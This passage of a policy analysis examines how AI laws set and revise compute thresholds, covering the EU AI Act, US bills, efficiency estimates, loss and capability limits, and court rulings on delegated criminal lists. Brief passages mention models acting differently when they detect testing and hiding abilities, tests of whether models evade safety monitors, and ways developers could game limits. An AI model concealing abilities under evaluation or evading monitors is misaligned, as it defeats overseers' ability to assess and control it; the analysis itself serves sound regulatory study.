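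### What happens above 10^25 FLOP

The AI Act entered into force in August 2024. Its strictest rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks, apply to those with "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 51*, an official copy of the law as it stood on 27 July 2026, puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

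This wording covers whichever models are leading at the time, so a model it covered in 2024 might not be covered in 2027. A definition of superintelligence instead describes a fixed level of ability, however many systems reach it.

Article 51 makes the term "high-impact capabilities" usable by presuming that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The total includes pre-training, fine-tuning and the production of synthetic data for training. Four outside experts advised the Commission's science service on this rule. Their report, *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), warns that any definition of what counts toward the total gives developers a reason to choose designs that technically comply but defeat its purpose.

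A company may still train and sell a model above the threshold, but it must evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against cyberattack. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

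A wrong compute threshold does less harm under the EU's rules than under a ban, so the EU can revise its threshold more slowly. If the EU's threshold is too low, a company does some unnecessary testing and paperwork. If it is too high, the duties don't apply to a dangerous model until the Commission notices it. Under a ban, a threshold that is too low outlaws harmless work, and one that is too high may let somebody build the system the ban is meant to prevent.

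### Contesting the label, and applying it below the threshold

A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that a model will cross it. Under the Commission's *Article 52*, the developer may argue in the same notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. The developer has to prove this, and the Commission must reject arguments that are too weak. The argument has to rest on what the model can do, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

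A ban could offer the same right, but developers would have to make their case before training, when nobody can test the model. Erben and colleagues suggest that a company usually knows one to three weeks before the main training starts that a run will exceed the threshold. That leaves little time for a hearing, though they add that a regulator could ask for notice once the company has allocated its chips.

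The Commission can also designate a model that stays below 10^25 FLOP. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII, a technical annex to the Act. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute or a substitute measure such as cost or energy use, and the model's kinds of input and output (artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website about the Act). The preamble adds the model's autonomy, its access to tools and its number of users. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only with new, objective and detailed reasons. The Commission may update the criteria by delegated act.

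Designation lets the regulator cover a small but unusually capable model without first changing the compute threshold, partly as the general purpose criterion covers unlisted chemicals. But several of the criteria for designation, such as the number of users, describe a model that is already on sale, which is too late for a ban.

### A panel that can raise an alarm

A scientific panel of sixty independent experts advises the Commission's AI Office on enforcement. Members serve in a personal capacity for renewable two-year terms and are subject to conflict-of-interest rules. If the panel suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that it meets the conditions in Article 51, it can issue a "qualified alert" by simple majority. The alert allows the Commission to demand information, evaluate the model and request safety measures, and may lead to designation (artificialintelligenceact.eu,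 *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, 2026).

If a third of its members agree, the panel may also ask for documents from a developer, but the AI Office can refuse the request. Article 51 gives the panel no vote on the threshold. The preamble says only that the AI Office should consult scientists, industry and civil society when the threshold needs adjusting. The EU's experts therefore have more power over a single model than the chemical weapons regime's Scientific Advisory Board has over a single chemical, but no more power over the general rule.

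The panel also started late. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission planned to rely on the panel's alerts from August 2025, a year before the Commission gained full powers of investigation. It did not appoint the members until 1 June 2026, so nobody could issue an alert for the first ten of those twelve months. A law that depends on expert warnings could avoid this problem by requiring the government to appoint the experts before the duties begin.

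On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which people lost control of AI models. The panel also discussed recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, and whether people can still monitor models effectively. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, a page last updated on 5 November, mentions the meeting but no qualified alert. The panel has apparently discussed the risks that worry supporters of a superintelligence ban without yet using its main formal power.

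### A quick procedure that nobody started

Under Article 51, the Commission "shall" adopt delegated acts to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. It may also supplement the benchmarks and indicators used to assess models. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), an official set of answers, says that the Commission could adjust the number or introduce additional thresholds. It could therefore add a test score alongside the compute figure if compute became a poor guide. A change takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects.

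The word "shall" makes this a duty, but the law sets no deadline and leaves the Commission to judge when a change is necessary. Events since mid-2025 show how long that judgement can take.

The European Commission published its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. The guidelines explain the existing rules, including how to contest the presumption, and keep the 10^25 threshold. According to Technology's Legal Edge, they also treat a smaller, more efficient version of a general-purpose model as general-purpose if the larger original met the test. Officials can settle some questions of coverage by interpretation, but they need a delegated act to change the threshold.

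Later that month the Commission was preparing to brief the member states on an update. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who now sits on the scientific panel, also supported a revision.

An internal note from February 2026 listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, but put the criteria for systemic risk among the items to be set aside, perhaps until after 2026 (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). By 9 April, the Commission still had not committed to changing the threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to and tens of models were expected to cross it within months (Bertuzzi, *AI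 model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026).

Meanwhile, the EU amended the Act itself. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of simplifications that the Commission proposed in November 2025, became law on 8 July 2026. It left the threshold at 10^25, in line with the Commission's wish to keep the number separate from the simplification reforms. There is no clear sign of a delegated act on the threshold since then, but the official text dates from July, so a later proposal is possible.

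The full legislative procedure took about eight months, while the one meant to be quicker had produced no change a year after the Commission prepared to brief governments on it. Most of the delay in the Novichok amendment also came before anyone started the process. Drafters of an AI annex could at least make such inaction visible by setting a date by which the responsible body must either revise the threshold or publish its reasons for keeping it.

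### Why the outside experts wanted a higher number

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gathered a pool of 15 outside experts between September 2024 and June 2025. Their six studies informed the July guidelines, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025). Erben and colleagues recommended in their study that the threshold be raised to 10^26 FLOP. This is the view of the four experts, and the Commission has not adopted it as its position.

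They had a practical reason, since regulators can examine only so many models, and the experts thought the threshold should single out the 10 to 20 most advanced. Their forecasts of how many models would have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by dates between August 2025 and August 2026 ran from 25 to 2,007. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. Each model could have its own evaluator at the low end of the forecasts, but each evaluator would have about 56 models at the high end. The range is too wide to give much idea of the likely number, but it shows why a regulator might hesitate to lower the threshold.

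Erben and colleagues recognise that better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold, but society may also learn to cope with abilities that once seemed dangerous, which would justify raising it. They regard lowering the threshold as a last resort because it would cover many older models, and they would rather use other means, such as designation, for efficient small models.

A superintelligence ban could not follow this advice. The EU wants to examine the leading models, so its threshold can rise as those models use more compute. A ban has to stop anyone from reaching a given level of ability, so its limit must fall as that level takes less compute to reach, even if the regulator then has more activity to police. If neither limit is updated, the EU's will cover more models each year as training runs grow, but the ban's will let developers get closer to superintelligence without breaking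 the law.

The experts compared three ways of updating the number:

- **An automatic formula.** The threshold could sit at a tenth of the largest known training run. It would need no vote, but it would make planning harder, and laboratories could influence it by choosing which runs to disclose.
- **Fixed reviews.** Officials could consult industry and specialists once or twice a year. Companies would know when to expect a change and might time their training runs around it.
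- **A standing body.** Specialists could follow the technology continuously and act when they saw a reason. This would need permanent staff, and developers might face a change at any time.

They leaned towards the standing body, with reviews twice a year, and thought emergency changes might be needed between reviews. Training runs typically last two to six months, so they also wanted regulators to publish the likely range of future thresholds.

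The automatic formula would not work under a ban. Suppose the limit is 10^25 FLOP and everyone obeys it. If the formula uses the largest run of the past year, the next limit would be 10^24, and the one after that 10^23, whether or not AI had become more dangerous. If it uses the largest run ever made, the limit would never change. An automatic rule for a ban would have to adjust for improvements in algorithms, and Erben and colleagues note that measuring those at the largest scales is prohibitively expensive.

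### Who may redefine a "frontier model" in the United States

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 gave the Commerce Department more freedom than the EU gives the Commission. It required developers to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and on some biological models above 10^23. These thresholds applied only until the department defined its own technical conditions, which it could then update regularly without asking Congress. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have kept the 10^26 threshold, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was finished.

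California's SB 1047 would have put a similar power into a statute. Its initial thresholds were 10^26 operations and a training cost of more than $100 million. From 2027, a state agency would have set the compute threshold by annual regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. The agency could not have changed the cost threshold, so lowering the compute threshold would not have brought a dangerous model that cost $90 million to train under the law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, partly because he thought a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence about smaller ones.

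The state's next attempt, SB 53, became law in 2025 and delegates much less. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. The first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027, so it is too early to know whether legislators will follow them.

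Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a federal proposal on 4 June 2026 that follows the same approach (Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026)). Their discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), again sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The director of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, would recommend new definitions to Congress every year from 2028. The director would have to consult academics, companies and open-source developers, and consider whether people can tell if the law applies to them.

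Congress would keep the power to decide which companies are covered but delegate many decisions about what those companies must do. For example, the Commerce Department could set the thresholds companies use to assess catastrophic risk. It could also decide which changes to a model count as a "substantial modification". Because compute spent on such modifications counts towards the 10^26 total, the department might slightly change who is covered without changing that number. The rule for counting FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would allow a similar change.

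The federal draft also has a revenue test that would be dangerous in a ban. A company counts as a "frontier developer" only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but sold little would fall outside the law, however large its model.

The draft would require large developers to hire licensed auditors, and the director would have to revoke an auditor's licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. The draft has no such safeguard for the compute figure. The frontier rules would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If Congress had passed them on the day they were released, only two annual recommendations would have fallen due before the rules expired.

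The proposal would override state laws on the development of AI models for the same three years. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares it with frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Depending on how courts read the clause, it could suspend the definitions in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, as well as California's annual review before that review had led to any changes.

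The table runs from the strongest delegation to the weakest:

| Law or proposal | Who could change the compute threshold | Main check | Use by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order of 2023 | Commerce Department | The president could revoke the order | Department proposed keeping 10^26; order revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | State agency, by annual regulation | Approval by an expert board | None; vetoed in September 2024 |
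| EU AI Act | European Commission, by delegated act | Parliament or Council may object | No change by late July 2026; none known since |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Congress, after annual recommendations | Ordinary legislation | None; still a discussion draft in June 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature, after annual recommendations | Ordinary legislation | First recommendations due by 1 January 2027 |

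The two strongest delegations were revoked or vetoed before anyone could test them. This is only weak evidence that delegation itself is unpopular, because Trump revoked a whole policy on AI and Newsom objected to regulating models by size and cost. But it shows that a flexible threshold can be lost along with the law that contains it. SB 1047 was the only one of the five that would have required an agency to issue new figures every year, so there is still no record of whether such a duty would work.

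## Measurements of how fast a threshold goes out of date

An agency that had to revise a compute threshold every year would need to know how far to move it. By the best available estimate, the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train in December 2026 could be matched with 10^24 FLOP in mid-2029. The estimate is very uncertain, and some data from 2026 suggest that progress has sped up.

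### Where the sixfold estimate comes from

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or standard tests, into one scale that tracks AI ability over several years. No single benchmark could cover that period, because most become too easy within years or even months.

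Their statistical model gives each AI model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D. It predicts scores with the formula

score = σ(α(C − D)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve running from 0% to 100%, and α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. An AI model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Researchers can then compare two models that never took the same test, provided that enough other models link the tests.

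Ho and colleagues next related capability to training compute F:

C = k ln F + b.

Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the training methods. The estimate of k comes from three families of Meta's LLaMA models, because the models within each family share the same methods and data. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

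Small changes in k change that result a lot. Using the LLaMA 2 family alone gives a fourfold annual saving, and using LLaMA 3.1 gives twentyfold, although Ho and colleagues trust the LLaMA 3.1 figure less. Their full range runs from no saving to fiftyfold. When they tracked the models with the best methods at each date instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

The researchers also assumed that better methods save the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this. If a ban stopped anyone from training above 10^24 FLOP, the assumption would matter more, because an expert body would have to measure progress on small runs and hope that the result held for large ones. The body might also want its own estimate, since Google DeepMind funded this one.

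### What a fixed limit loses

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today. If the requirement falls sixfold a year, it will reach 10^24 FLOP in about 2.6 years (ln 100 / ln 6). At the slower LLaMA 2 rate, this would take 3.3 years. A limit would have to fall just as fast to keep its original effect. At the sixfold rate, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would have to drop to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two.

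The last column below shows the factor by which the compute requirement would fall in 600 days, which is how long it took to list Novichok agents.

| Annual saving | Basis | Time to halve | Time to fall a hundredfold | Fall in 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | LLaMA 2 family | 6 months | 3.3 years | 10 times |
| Sixfold | Central estimate | 4.6 months | 2.6 years | 19 times |
| Ninefold | Models with the best methods | 3.8 months | 2.1 years | 37 times |
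| Twentyfold | LLaMA 3.1 family | 2.8 months | 1.5 years | 137 times |

MIRI's draft treaty would start with a limit of 10^24 FLOP. After 2.6 years at the central rate, a developer could get the same abilities from 10^22 FLOP, which is about a week of computing on the 16 H100 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored.

A ban might slow the progress that makes its thresholds go out of date. Developers would run fewer large experiments, and MIRI's draft would also restrict research on more efficient methods. The historical rate of progress comes from a period when companies could train as much as they could afford, so it may overestimate the rate under a working ban.

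It may also be too low for the world as it is. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analysed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models. Pretraining loss, which falls as a model gets better at predicting text, dropped by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026. Since February 2026 it has fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Better methods and more compute both lower loss, so the faster fall does not mean that efficiency is improving seven times faster. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from the AI newsletter Don't Worry About the Vase, expresses doubt about that explanation but notes that OpenAI tested the models on only a little text.

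According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an earlier acceleration came in April 2024, when the top score on its capability index began rising 90% faster. This was roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. An expert body would want to notice such a change quickly. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of progress within two or three months, but it also raised a false alarm in an average of 38% of the simulations in which the pace had not changed. A regulator could reasonably start a review in response to such a signal, but should not cut the limit automatically.

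### Counting the models above a line

Forecasts of how many models will exceed a threshold help a regulator plan its workload. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates that 23 models were above 10^25 FLOP at the end of 2024, close to the 24 that Epoch AI had found. Its median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 models above 10^25 FLOP and 81 above 10^26. It gives a 5% chance that the first count will exceed 306 and a 5% chance that the second will exceed 148.

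The forecast for 10^26 may be too high. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that outsiders have long overestimated the compute needed to train the biggest models. A regulator without the power to demand the figures could misjudge both how many models exceed its threshold and how fast methods are improving.

Under a ban, a useful measure would be the number of models below the limit that match the abilities of older models above it. If that number rose, the limit would be too high. The number of new models above the limit would be less useful, because it would be zero if everyone obeyed the ban.

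### What a training count leaves out

Some of the Claude models that Anthropic trained with less than 10^26 FLOP in 2026 advanced the frontier of AI. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, the company's co-founder clarified that this figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the disclosure does not rule out Anthropic's largest models having used more. The 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's SB 53 and the federal draft may therefore still cover the strongest systems, but it has already missed others that were at the frontier when they were released.

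A law can include reinforcement learning in a single compute total, but that total weights every operation equally, and an operation spent on reinforcement learning may add much more ability than one spent on pretraining. MIRI's draft partly addresses this by setting a stricter limit on compute for post-training.

Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model on the outputs of a stronger one, is harder to count because the new model benefits from compute that somebody else used earlier. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their efficiency estimate because this hidden contribution could distort the results. The same difficulty would arise under a ban, since people could distil the large models that are already free to download. If the rule counted only the final training run, the developer might stay far below the limit, but if it added the stronger model's compute, even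 a small distilled model might be illegal.

A training limit also does not restrict what happens after training. A model can use more compute on each problem, which changed the result in the AI Security Institute's simulated cyberattack. A company could also run thousands of copies of a lawful model on one project. Together, the copies might achieve what no single copy could, without changing the training total.

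In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that AI companies record the purpose of every computing job and the hours of chip time it used. A regulator could then limit the share of computing used to make AI more capable. In their illustration, that share falls from 66% to 20%. They admit that companies determined to cheat could defeat their basic method, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6%.

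Someone would still have to classify each job. Westover and Sheffield would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let dangerous work go uncounted. They note that the simplest robust rule would count everything an AI company does, but that would leave companies no computing time for safety research outside the limit. The annex would also need conversion rates for different chips, because a new chip can do much more in an hour than an old one.

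### Limiting pretraining loss instead

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposes comparing models from different developers by their perplexity, which is another way of expressing pretraining loss. Developers would agree not to go below a certain loss until people could understand and monitor AI well enough. An advantage over a FLOP limit is that if a new method reaches the same loss with a sixth of the compute, the developer still hits the limit at the same point. Developers can also measure loss during a run and stop before crossing the limit.

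OpenAI's own models show the weakness. As Faisal reports, Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks much as Ho and colleagues did:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

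A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning. Kaplan therefore regards loss as only a rough lower bound on what a model can do, whereas a ban needs an upper bound.

A loss limit would go out of date as well. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov found that capability among open-weight reasoning models with the same pretraining loss rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight reasoning models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Ho and colleagues estimate that better methods alone add about 0.3 capability units a year, compared with total growth of 0.55 at the frontier, which suggests a similar relative rate for a fixed compute limit. The two studies used different models,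 so the similarity may be a coincidence, but there is little reason to expect a loss limit to last much longer than a compute limit.

A loss threshold would also be difficult to set. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of roughly 0.68 to 0.7, but does not know what they will be. A regulator also cannot apply the same number to every company. Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) points out that Anthropic's models divide words into more tokens than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token without making them more capable. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, 2026) think an outside organisation could fix this fairly easily with a shared test set.

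Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A developer could train a very capable model never to write the letter Z. Its measured perplexity would then be infinite, because it would assign zero probability to any text containing a Z. An auditor would spot that trick, but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep improving their methods while they waited at the limit, then advance very quickly once somebody raised it or broke it. Larsen and colleagues still support a loss limit as part of a wider scheme, because they think even a temporary slowdown would be worthwhile.

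Kaplan would replace the single loss limit with three measures: a capability score taken after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade safety monitors, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Independent auditors inside the companies would check the results. Separately, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on AI's part in the company's research, how well the company oversees AI agents, and how it divides its computing.

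### Measuring ability directly

A capability threshold applies regardless of how a developer produced the ability, so better training methods do not weaken it. In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Hendrycks and colleagues tried to define such a threshold precisely. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They score AI systems from 0% to 100% on abilities taken from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human intelligence, where 100% means AGI.

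The human standard stays fixed as AI improves, which suits a law. But the scale ends at the level of an educated adult, so a ban on superintelligence could use it only as an early limit, for instance by forbidding systems that score above 90%. A total score can also hide a dangerous strength. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) reports that models tested with this approach did very well on knowledge but had critical weaknesses, especially in long-term memory storage. A system that is superb at hacking but has a poor memory might score below the limit, so an annex would need separate limits for the abilities that worry people most.

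The same assessment found that the definition does not specify whether a system qualifies if it performs well only when a person prompts it, a question a court would need answered. Someone would also have to choose how to adapt the human tests for machines and how much weight to give each test.

A combined index such as Epoch's gives similar discretion to whoever selects the benchmarks. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones would roughly double its influence, even though the questions stayed the same. An expert body could therefore move some models across a legal limit without changing the number in the annex. Measurement error could also put a model on the wrong side of the limit. Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from November 2025, a score of 154, with an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If the limit were 155, nobody could say with confidence whether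 the model was legal.

The annex would also have to specify how reliably a model must succeed. An employer may need a system that gets a task right nearly every time, but a hacker can let a model try a hundred times and use the one attack that works. Thresholds for dangerous skills should therefore depend on a model's best performance. A definition such as "outperforms humans on essentially all tasks" arguably also requires consistency, so a system could cross a dangerous-skill threshold long before it met that definition.

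A test can go out of date even when the standard does not. If every new model gets nearly full marks, the test no longer shows how much more any of them can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* notes that AI companies justify releasing models partly with evidence of what those models cannot do, and suggests testing them on unsolved problems. This would postpone the difficulty, but regulators could not easily schedule such tests because they would not know in advance how hard each problem was. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, warned in 2025 that capability-based rules rely on accurate evaluations, which the science was not on track to provide.

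Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Pachocki, quoted by Davidmanheim, expects this awareness to increase as pretraining improves. A low score would then be weak evidence that a model lacked an ability. Auditors could train the model further to bring out hidden abilities, as Larsen and colleagues suggest for detecting cheating, but could not be sure they had found them all. A high score is more trustworthy, so capability tests are better at showing that a limit is too loose than at showing that it is safe.

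### A timetable for the annex

For a ban, training compute is still the most useful main threshold, because it is the only one of these measures that an inspector can apply before a training run begins. The other measures could help the expert body decide when to lower the compute threshold.

| Measure | When a regulator can apply it | What goes out of date | Suggested revision |
|---|---|---|---|
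| Training compute | Before training | The limit, as methods improve | Every six months |
| Pretraining loss | During training | The limit, as later training improves | Every six months |
| Capability score | After training, or on an unfinished model | The tests, as models master them | New tests at least once a year |
| Chip time by purpose | Continuously | Conversion rates and categories of work | With each new generation of chips |

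These intervals are judgements based on the estimates above. If the compute needed for a given capability fell sixfold a year, a body that met every six months would have to divide the compute limit by about 2.4 each time, or by 2 if the fall were fourfold. A tenfold safety margin would last 15 months at the faster rate and 20 at the slower. The Novichok procedure took nearly 20 months, and one Wassenaar change took the full 20 to become EU law. The legislature could put the expected cuts in the annex from the start and let the body correct them, so that a late decision would not leave the old limit in force.

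Meetings every six months would not be enough if progress sped up sharply. The body should also meet when a model below the limit shows an ability that the limit was meant to prevent, or when AI takes over much more of the research that makes training cheaper.

Even revising a compute limit on time would not keep it effective indefinitely. At the central rate, MIRI's limit would have to fall from 10^24 to 10^20 FLOP in just over five years, and a single H100 could perform 10^20 FLOP in a little over a day. Inspectors could not realistically find every such chip, so by then the ban would depend on having slowed the research itself.

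## Court rulings on crimes whose scope is set by a delegated list

If an expert body cut a compute limit every six months, the scope of a crime would change just as often. Courts have had to decide whether anyone except a legislature may change what counts as a crime, and whether people can still tell what the law forbids. American courts have let agencies fill in the details of crimes for more than a century, as long as Congress sets the policy and the penalty. European judges also accept such delegation, but Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let a ministry choose which breaches were crimes. These cases involved sheep, drugs, guns and beef labels, and few carried penalties close to the life sentences in ControlAI's British draft.

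### What Congress must decide for itself

*United States v. Grimaud* (1911) concerned two men charged with grazing sheep on a Californian forest reserve without a permit. Congress had told the Secretary of Agriculture to make rules to protect the reserves, and had set a penalty of up to a year in prison for breaking those rules. The Secretary required permits for grazing. The Supreme Court upheld the charges because Congress itself had made it a crime to break the rules, and the Secretary had only supplied the details.

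Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which means stating the general policy and the limits of the agency's power. According to the Harvard Law Review's comment on *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Court has struck down a statute for excessive delegation only twice, both times in 1935. Both laws carried criminal penalties. One let the President ban certain oil shipments without any guidance on when to do so, and the other let trade associations draft binding codes for their own industries. A superintelligence ban that let AI companies write the technical annex would have much the same defect as the second law.

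### Emergency drug scheduling

The Controlled Substances Act of 1970 is the closest American precedent for an AI annex. It sorts drugs into five schedules, and the Attorney General can add a drug by regulation. Making or selling the drug then becomes a crime, with the heaviest penalties for Schedule I.

By the early 1980s this procedure was too slow. Justice O'Connor (1991), in *Daniel Touby et ux. v. United States*, explained that officials typically needed 6 to 12 months to list a new drug. Chemists used that time to sell "designer drugs", which had similar effects to listed drugs but a slightly different structure. In 1984 Congress therefore added an emergency procedure:

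| | Ordinary procedure | Emergency procedure in 1991 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Attorney General must consider | Eight factors | Three of the eight, and whether listing is necessary to avoid "an imminent hazard to the public safety" |
| Health department | Evaluates the drug and can block the listing | Receives notice and may comment |
| Public | Comments and a hearing | 30 days' notice |
| Duration | Indefinite | One year, plus six months if the ordinary procedure is under way |
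| Challenge in court | Available once the drug is listed | Only as a defence to a prosecution, until a permanent listing |

The Attorney General had passed the emergency power to the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which used it in 1987 to list a stimulant called Euphoria. While the temporary order was in force, DEA agents found a working drug laboratory in the home of Daniel and Lyrissa Touby. A jury convicted them, and they received sentences of 42 and 27 months, according to the appeals court's ruling in *United States v. Touby*. The DEA later made the listing permanent.

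The Toubys argued that Congress should give more guidance when an agency's rules create crimes. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law without deciding that question, because the emergency procedure would have passed even a stricter test. Congress had placed several specific restrictions on the Attorney General, who had to find an imminent hazard, weigh the three factors, and find that the drug met the ordinary criteria for Schedule I, including a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use.

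The couple also objected that one official could both list a drug and prosecute people for making it. O'Connor replied that the Constitution divides power between the branches of government but does not dictate how the executive divides its own. Although that settles the constitutional point, a legislature could still sensibly separate the two jobs. The health department's veto partly does this under the ordinary procedure.

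An AI law could copy the emergency procedure almost directly. In the earlier invented case, 90 days' notice of a lower limit let a developer with a thousand chips finish its run before the limit took effect. With 30 days' notice, the same developer, starting on the day of the announcement, would have reached only 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, below the new limit of 4 × 10^24. The evidence requirements would be harder to copy. The three factors concern a drug's existing record of abuse, so officials can act only once people are taking it. A body trying to prevent superintelligence would have to act on forecasts and on tests of weaker systems.

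### Pressure for a stricter rule on crimes

The question the Court left open in 1991 came up again in *Gundy v. United States* (2019). Congress had required sex offenders to register, and let the Attorney General decide how this applied to roughly half a million people convicted before the law passed. Herman Gundy, one of them, had not registered after moving to New York. The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to three, but only because four justices read the law narrowly, as an instruction to register everyone as soon as feasible. Justice Gorsuch and two others dissented, and a fourth justice, who voted with the majority, was willing to reconsider the test in a later case.

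Hessick and Hessick (2021), in *Nondelegation and Criminal Law*, criticise the Court for applying the same permissive test to delegations in criminal law as to all others. Judges already give defendants special protections, such as resolving ambiguities in their favour, and requiring more precision from Congress would be consistent with that.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court declined by six votes to three to tighten the general test. The case concerned payments that telephone companies make towards services for rural areas, schools and poor households. The challengers wanted Congress to state a maximum figure. The majority replied that an agency might still have almost unlimited power below that figure, while a standard in words could bind it tightly. The majority also accepted that the agency may change which services it funds as technology develops, because each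 service must still meet criteria in the statute. By this reasoning, Congress could delegate the setting of a compute limit without specifying a minimum and maximum, if it explained the limit's purpose.

The ruling permitted less delegation to private bodies. A private company calculated the payments, and the Court allowed this because the government agency had the final decision. An independent panel of AI scientists could therefore recommend thresholds to an American agency, but it could not safely be given the power to set them if it was a private organisation.

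US courts may also refuse to enforce limits set by an international body. In 2006 a federal appeals court refused to enforce limits on the pesticide methyl bromide. The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on the ozone layer, had agreed to those limits after the United States joined. The judges treated the limits as political commitments, partly because letting an international body make American law would raise serious constitutional questions. If the technical body in MIRI's treaty lowered its limit, Congress or a US agency would probably have to adopt the new figure before anyone could go to prison for exceeding it.

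Courts may still strike down some delegations. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, cites Justice Kavanaugh's remark that the acceptable degree of discretion depends on the scope of the power. The power to halt the largest technology companies' most expensive projects is very broad, so judges might expect Congress to provide detailed guidance.

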